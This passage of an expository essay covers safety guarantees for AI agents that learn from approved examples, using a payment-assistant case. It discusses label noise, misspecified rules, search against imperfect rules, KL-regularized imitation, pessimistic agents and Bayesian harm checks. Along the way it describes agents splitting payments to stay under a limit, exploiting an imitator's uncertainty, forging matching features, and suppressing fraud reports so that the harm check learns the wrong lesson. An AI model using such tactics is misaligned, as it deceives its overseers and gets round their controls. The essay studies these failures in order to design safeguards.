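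Recording refusals doesn't remove this problem. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives Kearns and Li's result for learners that see both permitted and forbidden acts. If an opponent can replace a share ε/(1 + ε) or more of the entries with anything, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε. For a 5% error, that ceiling is about 4.8%. Suppose two rules disagree only about consulting fees, which make up 5% of requests. The opponent adds consulting fees with the wrong label as often as genuine ones appear, so the record looks the same whichever rule is correct. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives a ceiling of 2ε/(1 + 2ε), about 9%, but in both versions the ceiling is roughly proportional to ε.

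Even rare errors matter more when an assistant learns from approvals alone. Suppose 1% of approvals are for consulting fees. The firm may permit these fees, or those approvals may be mistakes. The assistant can't tell which, because approvals don't show how often forbidden requests arrive. To be safe, it has to refuse any kind of request whose approvals could all be mistakes.

An assistant that only has to keep producing permitted acts can tolerate more errors in the record. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) considers records that may include forbidden acts and leave out permitted ones. It proves that a learner can still eventually stop making mistakes for every countable list of rules only if the share of forbidden acts in the record shrinks to zero.

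Any learner can fail if a constant share of the examples is wrong. Suppose a firm excludes one of ten infinite groups of suppliers, but the record includes all ten equally often. A tenth of the record is then wrong whichever group the firm excludes, so any supplier the assistant picks might be in the excluded group. Covering a good share of the permitted set is harder still. Mehrotra and colleagues show that infinitely many errors can prevent it, however rare they become, unless the examples arrive roughly in order from simple to complex.

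Any machine's data could be corrupted. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* points out that cosmic rays could, with tiny probability, flip bits in a computer's memory to form any false record. A guarantee for a physical system therefore always leaves some chance of failure.

### A rule the assistant never considered

Now suppose the record is clean, but the firm's rule isn't a rectangle. The firm permits payments of up to $500 from day 2 to day 10, and up to $100 from then until day 30. It has approved $480 after 5 days and $90 after 29 days. Any rectangle that includes both also includes $480 after 29 days, which the firm forbids.

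More approvals make this worse, because the assistant's box grows towards the full range of $0 to $500 and 2 to 30 days, and 57% of that range is forbidden. The firm cannot discover the problem by testing the assistant on further approved payments, since nearly all of them will fall inside the box.

The closure is still safe under some mistakes about the form of the rule. Suppose the firm requires a payment to satisfy two rules, and each is a candidate but their combination isn't. Every example satisfies both rules, so both are in the version space, and the closure lies inside each of them. Extra requirements are therefore harmless if each one is a candidate on its own. Alternative ways to qualify can break the guarantee, as with the rule above, which allows a payment that is either early or small.

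Adding two-rectangle rules to the candidates makes the assistant safe again, but then no number of approvals guarantees useful coverage. The firm could instead keep only single-rectangle rules and have someone check a random sample of the payments the assistant would allow. If all 300 payments in the sample are acceptable, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such payments are forbidden. If even one is forbidden, either the rule isn't a rectangle or some approval was wrong.

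A different kind of guarantee requires examples labelled as forbidden. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) describes learners that use such examples to almost never permit a forbidden action, while forbidding as few permitted actions as they can. They do this without assuming that any candidate rule is right.

Without such examples, the learner needs some assumption in their place. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study systems that must recognize cases from categories missing from their training data. They prove that this is impossible in several general settings and give conditions under which it is possible. Ben-David and colleagues cite work on this problem as implying that a learner can't in general approach the best achievable result, even with unlimited positive examples, if the true rule may lie outside the class.

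### Two payments at the same point on the chart

A supplier sends an invoice for $300, and a fraudster sends a copy with a different bank account. Both invoices are 12 days old when they arrive. They are the same point on a chart of amount and age, so no rule drawn on that chart can allow one and refuse the other.

Adding the bank account to the description solves this case, although the assistant then needs more approvals. But somebody has to know that the account matters. Recording everything doesn't work either, because similarity under a complete description may have nothing to do with safety. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* considered all the arrangements of atoms that are closer to one training burrito than any other training burrito is, and expected the vast majority to be toxic, because very few arrangements of atoms make food.

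Yudkowsky wanted the boundary drawn around the burritos themselves, not their images. For payments, that means checking where the money goes, not whose name is on the invoice. This is a good rule for choosing features, but the assistant has to infer causes from its data. If two causes produced identical data throughout training, the assistant can't tell from the examples which one the trainers cared about.

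Extra features can also exclude every safe act. In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) imagined that a distant gamma-ray burst had raised the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, throughout the food chain. Every training burrito has the higher level, so the AI learns it as a feature of burritos. By the time the AI has to make one, the level has fallen, and no ordinary burrito matches the examples.

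Suppose we then give the AI more options. Some training burritos came in tin foil and contained bits of metal, so the AI has learned that a little metal is acceptable. It can now fill a burrito with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon atoms, which brings the share of carbon-14 back up to the expected level. This burrito scores higher on the AI's measure of naturalness than any ordinary burrito.

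Taylor replied that a burrito full of such machines should itself count as very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but said that the examples only made metal unlikely, whereas they ruled out normal radiation altogether. He added that he might have chosen a better example. Taylor's objection shows that Armstrong's example works only if the measure misses the difference between foil and machines, and a good description might capture it. But the same problem can arise in other settings. If every approved payment carries a reference number from accounting software that the firm has since replaced, the only new payments that match the record are those with a forged number.

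When no ordinary option matches the record, the safest response is for the assistant to stop and ask a person whether the unusual feature matters. An employee can easily say that the old reference number doesn't. The assistant shouldn't search for ever stranger ways to match the record.

### Five payments of $450

Suppose the firm also limits its spending to $2,000 a month. It would accept a single $450 payment, but five of them come to $2,250, which is over the limit. Similarly, an assistant that isn't allowed to pay a $900 invoice might split it into two payments of $450, each of which looks fine on its own.

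The assistant can handle the monthly limit if each payment's description includes the total spent so far that month, which adds one measurement. This total doesn't help with other limits, such as one on the number of payments to a single supplier. To cover every possible interaction between payments within a month, the assistant would have to treat each month as a single act. A record of 480 payments, at 40 a month, would then supply only 12 examples, each needing a very long description.

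The guarantee can also fail when circumstances change. Suppose the firm runs short of cash and lowers its limit to $100. The old approvals were correct when the firm gave them, but they no longer show what is permitted, and the closure still allows everything it allowed before. Adding the date as a feature makes the closure too strict, because the box then ends on the date of the last approval and the assistant can't pay anything after that date.

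The firm could discard approvals after 90 days, but this reduces coverage and still leaves the assistant out of date for up to 90 days. It could also tell the assistant when the rule changes. Either way, a person has to decide which changes matter, since that can't be learned from the old examples.

### Searching for the best allowed act

Many learned rules are only approximately right, and the harm from their mistakes depends on how hard a planner searches. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the proposals a rule allows is a forbidden payment. Forbidden acts often score well, since a firm only needs to forbid acts that someone would gain from. The table assumes they always score highest.

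| Proposals that the planner compares | Chance that it picks a forbidden one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If the closure is calculated exactly and the premises hold, the chance is zero in every row. A box is easy to calculate exactly, but a neural network trained to imitate the closure of a complicated class will make errors that a planner can find.

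The same thing happens with scores. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of simulated environments, training an agent harder on an imperfect reward eventually lowers its performance on the true goal. The paper proposes a rule for stopping training early and proves that it avoids this decline. However, stopping early also loses any improvement that further training could safely have made.

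### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often limit a language model's search in another way. They first train a base model to imitate human text, then train it further with rewards while penalizing it for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a) and the imitator takes it with probability β(a), the divergence is

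KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a)).

This divergence averages over the agent's actions, whereas Taylor's bits of unnaturalness depend on the largest ratio. If the agent always does something that the imitator does with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to always do something that the imitator would do about 1 time in 22,000.

The agent stays close to a learned imitator of people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes a large difference. If people themselves were the base model, no finite budget would let the agent do something they never do. Suppose a clerk never pays strangers, but the imitator has seen too few cases to be sure and gives such a payment a 1 in 1,000 chance. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite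 divergence from the clerk.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might predict the clerk and gives shorter programs more weight. Each such program has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until a particular event, such as the first invoice in yen, and then does whatever earns the most reward. The addition can be short because "search for the plan with the most reward" is a short instruction even when the plan is complicated.

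Until a yen invoice arrives, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of earlier data can separate them. If the second is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. When the invoice arrives, the imitator assigns at least that much probability to the reward-seeking plan. Adopting the plan adds about 14 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, and the agent can then follow it indefinitely without adding more, even if no clerk would ever have done so.

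More training data helps very slowly. As the data grows, fewer simple events are left that have never happened before, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. But the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

To test whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the imitator. The agent earned more reward when a second model judged the student's replies to be more positive. The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

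The agents learned to say nothing, and the student often said nothing back. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because after those the imitator predicted that the silence would continue. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the conversations, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

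Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would go like this, so the agents probably moved further from human behaviour than from the imitator. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the share of empty replies was at least as large. A small average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence of safety.

The experiment supports the part of the argument about amplifying simple behaviour. It doesn't test the step about reward-seeking plans, because silence is simple in itself rather than the result of a clever search. The theorem concerns an imitator too demanding to build. Still, the imitator fails to rule things out because of justified uncertainty, which better prediction alone won't remove in new situations.

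The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps the more plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it.

| | Bank transfer | Card | Cheque | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account of the clerk | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Second account of the clerk | 70% | 10% | 20% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

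If the true account is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerk does. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the clerk, so it can't do anything the clerk never does. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent should ask for help with the remaining probability. The chance of asking falls to zero over time.

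The imitator keeps an account in the set if the account's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that account and all the more likely ones. For the true account to stay in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, α must be less than δ times the account's prior weight, which is the probability the imitator gave it at the start. If that weight is 1 in 1,000 and the firm accepts a 1% chance of failure, α must be below 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the true account's prior weight in advance, and nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but hesitate to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

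### Planning for the worst plausible world

The closure rejects an act if even one remaining candidate forbids it. An agent can be less strict by ignoring candidates that have become very unlikely. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies this to models of how the world works. Its agent keeps the most likely models, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. The agent may hand the decision to a mentor if the mentor seems able to do much better or if every plan might earn nothing.

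This agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before. Suppose the event is a payment to a sanctioned country. One of the agent's models matches the true world until the first such payment, after which all rewards are zero. Until someone makes that payment, this model fits the evidence as well as the truth does. If the agent keeps the model among its plausible worlds, it sees no value in making the payment. The imitator's problem came from the same kind of hypothesis, one that agrees with all past data and changes after a new event, but there it allowed the agent to misbehave.

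Let w be the prior weight of the true world and c the weight of the copy divided by w. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w).

With w = 1% and c = 1/1,000, a 99% guarantee requires β = 99.99999%. If the mentor first acts alone for long enough to bring w close to 100%, β = 99.999% is enough. The set of models must contain the true world and a copy of it for each event that the designers want to avoid. The designers don't have to describe or even think of these events, but the events must be simple enough for the models to detect.

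The guarantee covers only the first time something happens, so if the mentor once pays a sanctioned country by mistake, it no longer covers such payments. The agent also avoids harmless novelties until the mentor introduces them. It can still outperform the mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails at random, and heads earns twice the reward, so the agent learns to choose heads more often. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. But calculating its plans exactly is impractical unless the set of models is very simple.

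### Checking for harm before each act

Instead of building a pessimistic planner, developers could check each act that an ordinary planner proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that uses several theories, one of which is assumed to be right. It takes the highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories and blocks the act if that estimate is above a threshold. Averaging the estimates could understate the harm when the right theory predicts it but most of the others don't. Taking the highest estimate among all the theories would be safe, but one absurd theory could then block every act.

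They prove two main versions of the bound:

- **Independent data from an unchanging source:** After enough examples, it is sufficient to check the theory with the highest product of probability and estimated harm. The theorem doesn't say how many examples are enough.
- **Data that may depend on earlier acts:** The system checks every theory in a set built with α, as for the pessimistic imitator. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the set, provided that α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory.

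Both versions require the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. If it's missing, every plausible theory may underestimate the same danger.

Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a simulated gambling machine with ten possible actions. An unknown list of ten yes-or-no values determined the average reward of each action. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. The machine exploded if a reward was too high, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below about 1 in 20,000.

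With a very small α, the check blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often died. At values in between, the check performed about as well as averaging the theories' estimates, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The theorem rules out underestimating harm but doesn't limit how much the check can overestimate it. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems.

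The threshold applies to one act at a time, so small risks add up. If the check allows a 10% chance of an explosion at each of 25 steps, the chance of at least one explosion can reach 93%. A real version would also have to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and the agent proposing the acts might learn to exploit that network's errors.

The check also depends on how the system learns about harm. Suppose one theory predicts when fraud occurs and another predicts when the bank reports fraud. While the bank reports every case, both theories fit the data equally well. If the agent then suppresses a report, the missing report counts as evidence for the second theory, and the system learns the wrong idea of harm. With a small enough α, both theories will probably still be in the set before the first suppressed report. If the first theory also treats suppressing reports as harm, the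 check can block the agent's first attempt.
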